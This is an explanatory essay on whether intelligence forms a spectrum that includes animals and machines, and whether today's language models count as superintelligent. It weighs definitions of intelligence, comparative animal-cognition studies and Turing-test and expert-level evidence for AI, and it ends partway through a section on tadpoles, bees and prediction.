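# Is intelligence a spectrum that already includes machines, and does that make today's AI superintelligent?

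## What do "intelligence", "spectrum" and "superintelligence" mean in this debate?

Superintelligence is an intellect far beyond human ability. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed it for decades, usually as a machine that might exist in the future. Some writers now claim that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are already superintelligent. Engineers train these models on vast amounts of text, and often on images and code, until they can produce language and act through software. A single model can discuss contract law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar in one conversation.

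The claim relies on an older idea about minds, the spectrum view, which holds that intelligence comes in degrees and that humans share it with other animals and possibly with machines. If this is right, a machine can count as intelligent without being like a person, and one that outdoes people in some important way might count as more intelligent than they are. The economics writer Noah Smith has argued along these lines in an essay. Whether any such argument works depends heavily on what its author means by "intelligence", "spectrum" and "superintelligence", which people use loosely.

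### Two definitions of intelligence

Psychologists have never settled on a definition of intelligence. AI researchers mostly work with one of two.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists. The common features were an individual dealing with an environment, a goal at which the individual could succeed or fail, and a strong emphasis on learning, which implies that the environment holds surprises. They summarised intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and also turned this definition into a formula. An agent here is anything that perceives and acts. One of their examples is a cat that has learnt to hide when it hears the word "vet", a cue it acts on in time to achieve its goal of staying home. A cat that could also open latches, charm food out of strangers and find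 its way back across town would succeed in more environments, and so would be more intelligent. The definition applies whether the agent runs on neurons or silicon, which is why it appeals to people who want to compare animals with machines.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected that a system can do very well at a task without being good at learning, if its makers build in enough knowledge or give it enough practice. If two people who have never held a tennis racket take the same ten lessons, the one who then plays better has shown more of what Chollet means by intelligence. If one of them had already played for ten years, we could not compare their intelligence this way. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills, over some range of tasks, taking into account how far the new situations differ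 from the old ones.

His formal version separates the learner from what it learns. The learner goes through a series of training situations, gets feedback on its responses, and produces what he calls a skill program. The program then handles new situations without the learner, and its average score is its skill. Intelligence is a property of the learner, and depends on how little the learner needed to reach that level of skill.

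OpenAI's program Five had a great deal of skill but, on Chollet's account, rather little intelligence. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It had also only ever played a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of the full game's more than 100.

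Neither definition is the single correct one, and Chollet does not claim that his is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions of general machine intelligence, finds a risk in each. A definition based on performance can be so loose that existing systems meet it trivially. One based on learning efficiency can end up measuring skill at one type of puzzle, since the usual tests for it are abstract puzzles that people find easy. The two camps are also closer than they appear. When Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, they conclude that intelligence seems to be the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows, which Chollet could accept.

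For language models, though, the choice between judging intelligence by performance and judging it by efficiency matters a lot, because they have taken in far more text than anyone could read. Their results are impressive if only performance counts, but efficiency also depends on how much text they needed to achieve them. In George Musser's article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), the AI researcher Joscha Bach emphasizes efficiency, arguing that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn and reason better.

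### Crystallized and fluid intelligence

Psychologists make a similar distinction. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell distinguished crystallized abilities, which draw on accumulated knowledge and skill, from fluid abilities, which people use on unfamiliar problems. A vocabulary test measures crystallized ability. To measure fluid ability, psychologists often use Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker sees a sequence of simple shapes and picks the one that continues the pattern. Accumulated knowledge helps very little on this test. As Pothos and Widdows (2025) recount in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, fluid ability declines with age while crystallized ability grows.

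A retired doctor may know thousands more facts about disease than a first-year medical student, but the student may still be quicker at solving a puzzle that is new to both of them. If asked which of the two is more intelligent, most people would want to know what "intelligent" means in the question.

Legg and Hutter discuss a 1921 definition that equates intelligence with "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", and ask whether a library or the internet would then be intelligent. They answer that an agent must also be able to use its knowledge effectively for some purpose. A language model does better than a library on that test, since it can apply a fact to a user's question. But the test does not measure how much of a model's success comes from what it has stored and how much from working things out.

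### Three claims inside the word "spectrum"

"Intelligence is a spectrum" can mean several things, and writers often offer evidence for one of them as if it supported another.

The mildest reading of "spectrum" is that intelligence has degrees, with no sharp line between intelligent things and the rest. People who define intelligence differently can agree on this. Chollet writes that general intelligence is "not a binary property" but a spectrum, and under Legg and Hutter's definition an agent can succeed in few environments or in many.

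A bolder reading, that humans differ from other creatures in degree and not in kind, does not follow from the existence of degrees. Water cools gradually but still turns to ice at a certain point, and intelligence might likewise have risen gradually and changed in character somewhere between chimpanzees and people. Pothos and Widdows argue that no such change occurred. They list language, invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness as the ingredients of the greatest human achievements, and they think other animals have all of these except complex language. That is a big exception, given that they also call written language arguably the cornerstone of civilization.

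The boldest reading of "spectrum" is that all minds fit on one line, from less intelligent to more. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) call this the linear model and reject it in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. One can reject it and still hold that intelligence has degrees, as physical fitness does. Suppose a weightlifter scores 9 out of 10 for strength and 3 for endurance, while a marathon runner scores 3 for strength and 9 for endurance. Either of them could get fitter or less fit, so fitness has degrees. But which of them is fitter depends on how we weight strength against endurance, and no fact about their bodies settles that. The lifter wins by 7 to 5 if strength counts for two thirds of the total, and the runner wins by the same score if endurance does.

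The problem is worse with minds, because there are so many more abilities to weigh. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any proposed scoring system, another that is about equally plausible will give a very different result. They also think that any weighting of crystallized against fluid intelligence is arbitrary. On that view, the doctor and the student have no fixed ranking either.

Some comparisons hold under any weighting. For example, a second runner who scores 4 for strength and 10 for endurance is fitter than the first because she scores higher on both.

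### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

People usually describe progress in AI as a ladder. Narrow AI, which does one thing or a few, is at the bottom. IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a self-driving car could not make a valid move if you held a chessboard up to its camera, and that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

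Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a higher level. It means AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) describes machines that match humans in general intelligence as having common sense and "an effective ability to learn, reason, and plan" across many natural and abstract domains. Superintelligence is the highest level, and Bostrom doubts that progress toward it would pause at human level.

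The ladder wrongly treats how many kinds of task a system can handle and how well it handles them as a single measure. Musser points out that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. This explains some of the confusion about whether AGI exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who cares mainly about generality, thinks AGI arrived when machines started to have language. When OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, 2026, the company suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent. Musser observes that AI reached AGI years ago by some older definitions, but by others it still lacks essential faculties.

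Definitions of superintelligence have changed less. The standard starting point is the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

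He did not think a large memory was enough. He estimated that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer of the 1960s could already store that many without much difficulty. By his figures, such a machine could have qualified if holding more facts than any person were sufficient. He was impressed by how people recall the right thing at the right moment, but even recall was only part of it, since the greatest mental achievements "depend on more than memory".

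Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the cleverest people in nearly every field, and he counted social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as scientific creativity. He excluded companies and the scientific community, even though they can do things that no individual can, partly because they are not intellects and partly because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, you cannot have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

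The definition that most people now cite comes from Bostrom's 2014 book. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote it, an intellect is superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This is a little looser than earlier definitions. Good's required a machine to surpass even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. The 2014 wording allows a few exceptions, does not specify which humans to compare with, and lets the reader decide which domains are of interest. Even so, "greatly" and "virtually all" make the definition hard to meet.

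The book also distinguishes several kinds of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Knowing about more subjects than anyone else is not one of these kinds, although it might help a system achieve any of them.

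### The argument in four steps

With the vocabulary in place, the case for saying that superintelligence has arrived looks like this:

1. Intelligence comes in degrees.
2. Machines have some of it.
3. Large language models exceed every person in the breadth of their knowledge and in combining it.
4. Exceeding every person in that way is enough for superintelligence.

So superintelligence is already here.

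Many people accept the first two steps, that intelligence has degrees and that machines have some, but reject the conclusion. This is consistent, because those steps only place machines somewhere on the spectrum, possibly near the bottom. A cat has some intelligence too, but that doesn't make it superintelligent. The conclusion also requires steps 3 and 4.

Step 3 makes two factual claims, one about breadth and one about knowledge integration. Breadth is the number of fields in which a system performs competently. Knowledge integration means drawing a conclusion from facts that sit in separate sources or fields. A system could have broad competence but integrate knowledge poorly. The difference matters because recalling facts is a crystallized ability, whereas combining them in a way nobody has tried looks more like a fluid one.

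Step 4 is about what the word should mean, so no test score can establish it alone. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, breadth counts for a lot, as long as the model can use what it knows to reach goals. It counts for much less under Chollet's, because it may come from training data. A defender of step 4 must either argue that the things models do badly are not domains of interest under Bostrom's definition, or propose a different one.

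The linear model is not on the list, and the argument doesn't strictly need it. A machine that beat people by a wide margin at everything would rank above us on any weighting, like the second runner. A machine that is far ahead in most fields but behind in a few is more like the weightlifter, and its rank depends on what we decide to count.

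## Do animals show that intelligence comes in degrees?

The claim that intelligence comes in degrees is much older than computers, and most of the evidence for it comes from animals. Charles Darwin made the classic case in *The Descent of Man* (1871), arguing that the mental gap between people and the higher animals was immense but "certainly one of degree and not of kind".

Darwin's theory required the mental powers of humans and animals to differ by degree. Many people who could imagine the human body evolving from an animal's found the human mind too different to have the same origin. Darwin granted that nobody could believe our mental powers had developed gradually if animals had none, or had powers of a wholly different nature. So he looked for intermediate steps. He pointed out that a lamprey is much further from an ape in mental power than an ape is from a person, and that there are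 countless gradations between lamprey and ape.

Darwin's evidence was mostly stories. A pike in an aquarium spent three months ramming a glass partition to get at the fish on the other side. When the glass was removed, it left those fish alone, though it ate others. Monkeys in Paraguay learned faster. The naturalist Rengger gave them lumps of sugar wrapped in paper and sometimes slipped in a live wasp. After a single sting, a monkey would hold each packet to its ear and listen before opening it. If we think the monkey just forms stronger associations than the pike, Darwin asked, why should a similar difference between monkey and human require a fundamentally different mind?

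It's hard to compare animals fairly from stories like these. The pike and the monkeys had different senses and wanted different things, and many of Darwin's informants were hunters or travellers reporting a single memorable incident. His series also included human peoples, whom he ranked from "savage" to civilised, a ranking with no scientific standing.

Darwin was too cautious in supposing that an ape might crack nuts with a stone but would never think of shaping a stone into a tool. Chimpanzees shape sticks into tools, sometimes finishing them before use. Pothos and Widdows recount that New Caledonian crows make hooked tools for catching insects.

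Darwin also conceded that if abstraction and self-consciousness are unique to humans, they may be by-products of other advanced faculties, which in turn result mainly from the long use of a highly developed language.

### Toddlers and apes take the same tests

The human brain is about three times the size of a great ape's. The simplest version of Darwin's view would be that the human brain does what an ape's does, only better, with more memory, faster learning and longer plans. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested that idea against the hypothesis that children start with special skills for learning from other people, and use them to absorb what people in their culture have already worked out.

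The two ideas predict different results for very young children. If humans have more general intelligence, toddlers should beat apes by a similar margin at everything. If humans' special skills are social, toddlers should be ahead on social problems and roughly level on physical ones, at least before schooling affects their abilities.

The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant did 16 kinds of task over several days. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward and judging which of two quantities was larger. The social tasks included following someone's gaze, understanding a hint about where a reward was, and copying a solution.

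| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and the children did about twice as well on the social ones. The chimpanzees did much better on the stick task. These results are strong evidence against the idea that toddlers simply have more of every ability than apes.

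The tie could hide a real difference, though, because guessing shrinks differences in scores, and participants could get a right answer by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. Suppose food is hidden in one of two cups, and one species knows where it is on 40% of trials while another knows on 60%. If both guess the rest of the time, they will score 70% and 80%, so a 20-point difference in knowledge becomes a 10-point difference in scores. The physical tasks were still sensitive enough to show that orangutans did worse than the other two species.

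Humans also designed and ran all the tests, and the children had a parent in the room. Herrmann and colleagues replied that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether an ape's partner was a human or another ape. The apes were also bolder than the children around new people and objects. A harder problem is that the children did better at some physical tasks too, such as working out from a noise which cup held the reward. The researchers accept that the special human ability might be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

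These comparisons are of starting points. An adult engineer is better at physical problems than an adult chimpanzee. In Seed and Tomasello's (2010) account, all primates share a basic grasp of objects and space, and humans fairly recently evolved additional skills tied to their cultural way of life. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, which makes it hard to rank species in a single order.

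### Self-control in 36 species

Three species are too few to show whether abilities rise gradually across the animal kingdom. *The Evolution of Self-Control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014) pooled results from 567 mammals and birds from 36 species, using the same two tasks throughout.

In one task, an animal found food three times in the same container, then watched the experimenter move the food to another. It had to resist searching in the old place. In the other task, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to keep reaching round to the end instead of bumping into the wall in front of the food.

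Species that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.53. Animals with bigger brains did better on the cylinder task and on the combined score, where brain volume explained between 43% and 60% of the variation between species. Brain size relative to body size explained only 3% of the variation in the combined score. Among primates, species that eat a wider range of foods also did better, while group size made no difference. MacLean and colleagues used the scores to estimate how extinct ancestors would have performed. The estimated scores rose gradually along the line leading to apes, and capuchin monkeys reached a similar level separately.

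That is close to what Darwin would have hoped for, but parts of it look weak. The Asian elephant had the biggest brain but the lowest score on the container task. The sample also included few birds, and *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) reports that these birds match great apes despite having much smaller brains. Diet is also an unreliable explanation outside the primates. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025), a review, cites evidence that, among pheasants, the worse performers had more varied diets.

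There may be a break in the data. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) reanalysed the container task and found that only anthropoid primates, the group that includes monkeys and apes, did better than chance. If so, one form of self-control may have appeared fairly suddenly. But the comparison included just three species of birds and one of rodents, and with so few species it could easily have missed a real ability. Even a real break would not support human uniqueness, since monkeys would be on the same side of it as humans.

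It isn't clear that the cylinder test measures self-control in the ordinary sense either. Parrots are good at passing up a small reward now for a bigger one later. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) examines whether their trouble with the cylinder reflects a weakness in the birds or in the test. If an animal can wait for a better nut but still pecks at clear plastic, a low score on the cylinder test is weak evidence about its intelligence.

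### Is there one general ability to have more of?

People who talk about degrees of intelligence often assume that intelligence is a single trait. There is some support for this in humans, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Psychologists summarise the pattern with a statistical general factor, or *g*, which typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores.

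An animal might instead have a collection of specialised skills. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, mention digging wasps that measure a hole before putting a larva and its prey inside. A wasp interrupted at any point has to start again from the beginning, even though its behaviour looks thoughtful. Similarly, a bird that stores food might have a superb memory for places but no other exceptional ability.

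A single factor accounted for 38% to 43% of the variation in mice's performance across experiments on different kinds of learning, much as in people, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024). Most bird species tested gave similar results, though song sparrows did not. Results in primates are less consistent. *A Modular Mind?* (2012), which used individual data from seven primate species, notes that a single factor failed to explain chimpanzees' scores. Burkart and colleagues conclude that the evidence is consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but that researchers still need to check, especially in primates, whether the factor measures reasoning and flexibility.

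Several critics think even this goes too far. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction from which one can't infer how a mind works or evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make much the same objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

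A general factor in animals' test scores may not reflect a general ability. If some dogs in a study are hungrier than others and every task rewards them with food, the hungry dogs will try harder at everything, and the statistics will show a general factor even if the dogs have no general ability. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) reports a common factor in dogs but describes it as only a statistical construct until further tests validate it. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) also warn, in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, that the usual statistical techniques can produce spurious results when researchers apply them incorrectly.

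A general factor *across* species needs separate evidence. MacLean and colleagues found that species with better self-control also had more reports of innovation, tool use and deception in the wild, which looks like a general ability that varies between species. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009) points out that such correlations could come from some unrelated cause, so it examines differences between individual tamarin monkeys.

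I would therefore put limited weight on *g* here.

The *g* factor describes how individuals of one species differ from each other, and it has no unit that can be used to compare species. Finding *g* in mice would suggest that their minds are organised somewhat like ours, but it wouldn't show how much less intelligent a mouse is than a person, or whether the two can be ranked on a single scale.

### When chimpanzees beat people

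If some animals outdo people at mental tasks, humans are not at the top of every scale. The most famous example is Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees*, showed him five numerals on a touchscreen, hid them behind white squares, and had him touch the squares in numerical order.

When the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80% of trials right. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short to look around the screen, the students dropped to about 40% while Ayumu stayed near 80%.

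But Ayumu had practiced this kind of task a lot, and the students had practiced very little. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people extended practice, and both reached Ayumu's level. Cook and Wilson (2010) also found that trained people could do at least as well as he did. Practice can't explain everything, since Ayumu also beat his mother, Ai, who had worked with numerals for much longer. Young chimpanzees may well be very good at this task, but the claim that they are better than humans hasn't held up.

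The second example is a guessing game from *Chimpanzee Choice Rates in Competitive Games Match Equilibrium Game Theory Predictions* (Martin and colleagues, 2014). Two players each chose left or right without seeing the other's choice. The matcher won if the choices were the same, and the other player won if they differed. When all wins are worth the same, each player should be unpredictable and choose each side half the time.

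Unequal rewards for the matcher change how the opponent should play. Suppose the matcher gets three pieces of apple for matching on the left and one for matching on the right, while the opponent's rewards stay equal. The opponent should now choose left only a quarter of the time. The matcher then expects three quarters of a piece from either side (3 × ¼ on the left, 1 × ¾ on the right), so it can't gain by favoring one. This is the opponent's part of what game theorists call an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone.

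The chimpanzees' choices came closer to equilibrium than those of Japanese students or of villagers in Guinea. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that chimpanzees reason better about opponents, because a player can approach equilibrium by tracking which choices have won recently. Equilibrium play also isn't always the best play. Against someone who nearly always picks left, a matcher would win more often by picking left too.

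These studies support a modest version of the spectrum view, in which humans and chimpanzees overlap in some abilities, but they are poor evidence that chimpanzees are smarter than people in any broad sense.

### The case for a break

In *Darwin's Mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue against the view that human and animal minds differ only in degree. They accept that humans evolved from other animals, but argue that humans are the only animals that can reason about relations apart from how things look.

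In a matching test, an animal might see a card with two apples and have to match it either to a card with two bananas or to a card with a cherry and a plum. Neither of the other cards shows an apple, so the animal has to notice that the apples and the bananas are both pairs of the same fruit. Penn and colleagues think that animals that seem to pass such tests often use a perceptual shortcut. For example, 16 identical pictures look less varied than 16 different ones, so a pigeon could respond to the amount of variety without any idea of sameness. Pigeons do much worse when the displays contain only a few pictures, which fits this explanation.

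The theory is attractive because one missing ability would explain many differences at once. Understanding that a heart is to blood as a pump is to water requires thinking about the roles things play. According to the theory, understanding an invisible force, someone else's false belief, or who did what to whom in a sentence requires this too.

In *Relational Language Supports Relational Cognition in Humans and Apes*, one of the replies published alongside the article, Gentner and Christie (2008) agreed that relational thinking matters a great deal but attributed much of the human advantage to language. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can pass matching tests that other chimpanzees fail. If plastic tokens help an ape that much, thousands of words might help a child enormously. Darwin's concession about language also supports this view.

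Later evidence has also made it harder to claim that animals lack relational thinking entirely. Smirnova and colleagues (2015), in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, first trained hooded crows to match identical items. The crows then matched pairs of items by the relation within each pair, without training on that kind of problem. A sceptic can reply that two identical shapes side by side have a distinctive look, so the crows might still be using a shortcut. Even if they aren't, matching pairs of shapes is much simpler than the analogies people use in science. But Darwin's view predicts that animals such as crows would have simple forms of human abilities.

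Language is the hardest case for the view that intelligence comes in degrees. Animals communicate, and some learn many signs, but no other species has anything like human grammar, which lets a speaker build endless new sentences from familiar words. Pothos and Widdows make language their one exception, and connect it to what other writers have called a "community of knowledge", in which each of us depends on much that other people know.

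Cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it inherits, depends on the same sort of sharing. Chimpanzee groups have traditions, such as different ways of using tools, but these stay fairly simple. Human techniques accumulate until no individual could reinvent them. In the 1840s Sir John Franklin took two well-equipped ships into the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped them near King William Island, and all 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had lived for generations. The sailors were as intelligent as the Inuit, but they hadn't inherited the knowledge of how to live there.

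In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), Macphail argued that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence, of degree or of kind, among non-human vertebrates. A goldfish may do worse than a monkey on a test because it sees the display poorly, moves differently or doesn't much want the reward. Macphail thought researchers had to rule out such explanations before they could call the monkey more intelligent. He made an exception for humans, because of language, whereas Darwin saw intelligence rising gradually from lampreys to humans.

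Macphail's position is hard to refute because there is always another explanation to rule out. That is also its weakness, since failing to prove a difference doesn't show that there is none. Large studies with identical procedures have made it look less likely that species are equally intelligent. Still, the example of the parrots and the plastic cylinder shows that Macphail was right to worry that the same test may not measure the same thing in two species.

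### How much common descent proves

Evolution links the minds of related species through an unbroken line of ancestors. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor some six million years ago. If every generation since then were still alive, we could line them up, and no parent's mind would differ in kind from its child's. But nearly all of those generations have died out, and the minds of the surviving species can be very different.

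Darwin compared animals with children, asking at what age a baby becomes capable of abstraction or self-consciousness. Nobody can name the day, and he rightly took this to show that such powers can develop by tiny steps. But a newborn and an adult may still differ in kind, just as water that cools gradually still turns to ice.

So common descent can't settle whether humans and other animals differ in degree or in kind, and part of the dispute is over what "a difference in kind" means. If it means a difference that evolution couldn't have produced gradually, there is no good evidence for one. If it means an ability that humans have and other living animals lack entirely, grammar is a strong candidate. Both conclusions are compatible with the view that intelligence comes in degrees.

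Gradual change can produce a huge gap in achievement. Suppose each generation of a group invents ten new techniques and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If that share is half, the group will level off at about 20 techniques. At 90% it will level off at 100, and at 99% at 1,000. These numbers are made up, but they show how a modest improvement in copying can multiply what a group achieves, even if its members are no more inventive.

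Something like this may have happened to our ancestors. In Herrmann and colleagues' tests, toddlers and apes differed most in learning from a demonstration, the skill needed to pass on techniques. If passing on techniques explains much of human technology, then comparing a termite-fishing stick with a space telescope greatly exaggerates the difference between one chimpanzee's mind and one person's. That would also matter for warnings about AI that use the human-ape gap to show what a little more intelligence can do.

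## Do machines belong on the same spectrum as animals?

Crows, chimpanzees and people inherited their brains from shared ancestors, so their minds are at least related by descent. A language model has no such ancestors, so if it belongs on the same spectrum, the reason must be what it does or how it works.

### Judging machines by what they do

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to pass as the human. If interrogators can't reliably tell which is which, the machine passes. Turing argued that if we can't tell the two apart, we have no grounds for calling the person intelligent and the machine not.

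This game, now called the Turing test, is broader than a chess match because the interrogator can bring up almost any subject. Language models got close to passing a few years ago. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), the figures were 54% and 67%. Each interrogator in the 2024 study talked to only one partner, so they couldn't compare a machine and a person side by side.

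In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used the harder version of the test, with a person and a machine side by side. They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes.

| System | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 38% |
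| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

The persona was a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang and didn't know much about the world. When GPT-4.5 adopted this persona, interrogators judged it to be the human, rather than the real person, nearly three-quarters of the time. Without the persona, they usually identified the real person correctly.

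So the model did better by leaving most of its knowledge out of its replies. Interrogators mainly made small talk, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. One of the best reasons for judging a partner human was that the partner didn't know something. Some people chose ELIZA as the human because they thought no AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test directly measures how humanlike a system is, and should count as one piece of evidence about intelligence among others.

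Winning the Turing test still takes ability, since the model had to follow whatever the interrogator said and seem more human than an actual human. But the test measures resemblance to people, so it is a poor way to place either crows or machines on a spectrum of intelligence. A crow would fail it completely, and nobody takes that as evidence that crows are stupid.

### The argument in *Nature*

A wider range of evidence might do better. Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, argued this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment in *Nature*. They concluded that AI does already have human-level intelligence.

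Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. No one has mastered all of these tasks, and everyone makes mistakes, so they think it unfair to demand perfection or universal mastery from a machine. We also judge other people to be intelligent without looking inside their heads. When a new colleague fixes a bug, gets a joke and spots a hole in the budget, we conclude that she is intelligent, because that explains her behaviour much better than luck or memorised answers would. Chen and colleagues apply this reasoning, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation, to language models, and think the evidence is already stronger than what we ask of any individual person.

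In an article for the University of California, Erika Johnson describes how Chen and colleagues grade the evidence for general intelligence. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results at international olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues judged that leading models had reached the expert level. They don't require revolutionary discoveries for general intelligence, because very few people ever make one.

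Inference to the best explanation depends on the case against rival explanations. The best-known rival is that models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding them. If that were all they did, they should fail on problems that are really new. The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, cites a research system built on Google's Gemini that worked through 700 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. It solved five in ways that seemed new, and mathematicians confirmed that the solutions were correct.

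Another objection is that models don't pursue goals of their own and usually act only when a user asks. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could give wise answers without ever starting a conversation. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, was unconvinced. The commenter argued that nobody specifies the task in an unfamiliar situation, so a generally intelligent system must be able to work out what is worth doing. Models do differ from crows in this way, since crows look for food without a prompt. But Legg and Hutter's definition measures intelligence by how well an agent achieves goals, regardless of where the goals came from.

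Models also have no bodies. Chen and colleagues point out that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. But Hawking had a body, and could move around freely as a child. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Will Conner argued that people who think a body matters usually mean that intelligence requires adapting to feedback from an environment, and that an octopus's body would do as well as a human one. A model that runs code, reads the error message and tries again gets some feedback of this kind.

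Brian Leiter, the law professor who runs the blog, raised a more specific problem. Judges often leave some of their reasons, such as views about economic policy, out of their written opinions, so a model that learns law from those opinions decides cases like a law student. Another commenter replied that this makes the model ignorant, not unintelligent. That seems right, because a clever person who had read only the published opinions would make the same mistake.

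It is harder to answer the objection that children pick up concepts from a few examples, while models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. But by Chollet's definition the one-year master is more intelligent, just as the quicker of two tennis beginners is. The reply works only for people who already judge intelligence by performance. Someone who judges it by efficiency could accept every test result Chen and colleagues cite and still put models well below people, though probably not off the spectrum.

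*Turing cycles* (2026), a short critique of the *Nature* comment, argues that the question is flawed because human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

### Tadpoles, bees and prediction

The biologist Michael Levin would include far more than language models on the spectrum. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) describes his view as a continuum of cognition that runs from cells and tissues through whole organisms to engineered systems, all of which have some competence at reaching goals.

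Levin's laboratory scrambled the faces of tadpoles. The animals still tended to grow into fairly normal frogs, because their eyes, jaws and nostrils moved along unusual paths until they were roughly in the right places. Levin sees this as a simple kind of problem solving, since the tissue reached its usual form from a starting arrangement that would never occur in nature.

If tissue belongs on the spectrum, it would be odd to exclude a machine just because it has no neurons. But a thermostat also reaches a goal despite disturbances, for example by turning up the heating when someone opens a window. A spectrum that includes thermostats certainly includes language models, but being on it then means very little. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin take Levin's idea mainly as advice about method. They want researchers to measure what a system can do and how it responds to pressure or uncertainty, instead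 of first deciding whether it has a mind.

Gilestro, whose laboratory studies insects, makes a similar argument from bees. A bee's brain has only about a million neurons. In one experiment, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. On their turn, the watchers rolled the nearest ball, even though they had seen the other bee move one further away. They apparently understood the aim and weren't just copying the movement. Gilestro argues that if such behaviour is evidence of intelligence in a brain so unlike ours, similar behaviour should also be evidence of intelligence in a machine.

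The bees show that intelligent behaviour doesn't need a big mammalian brain, but they have neurons too, so they aren't evidence that it's possible without neurons.

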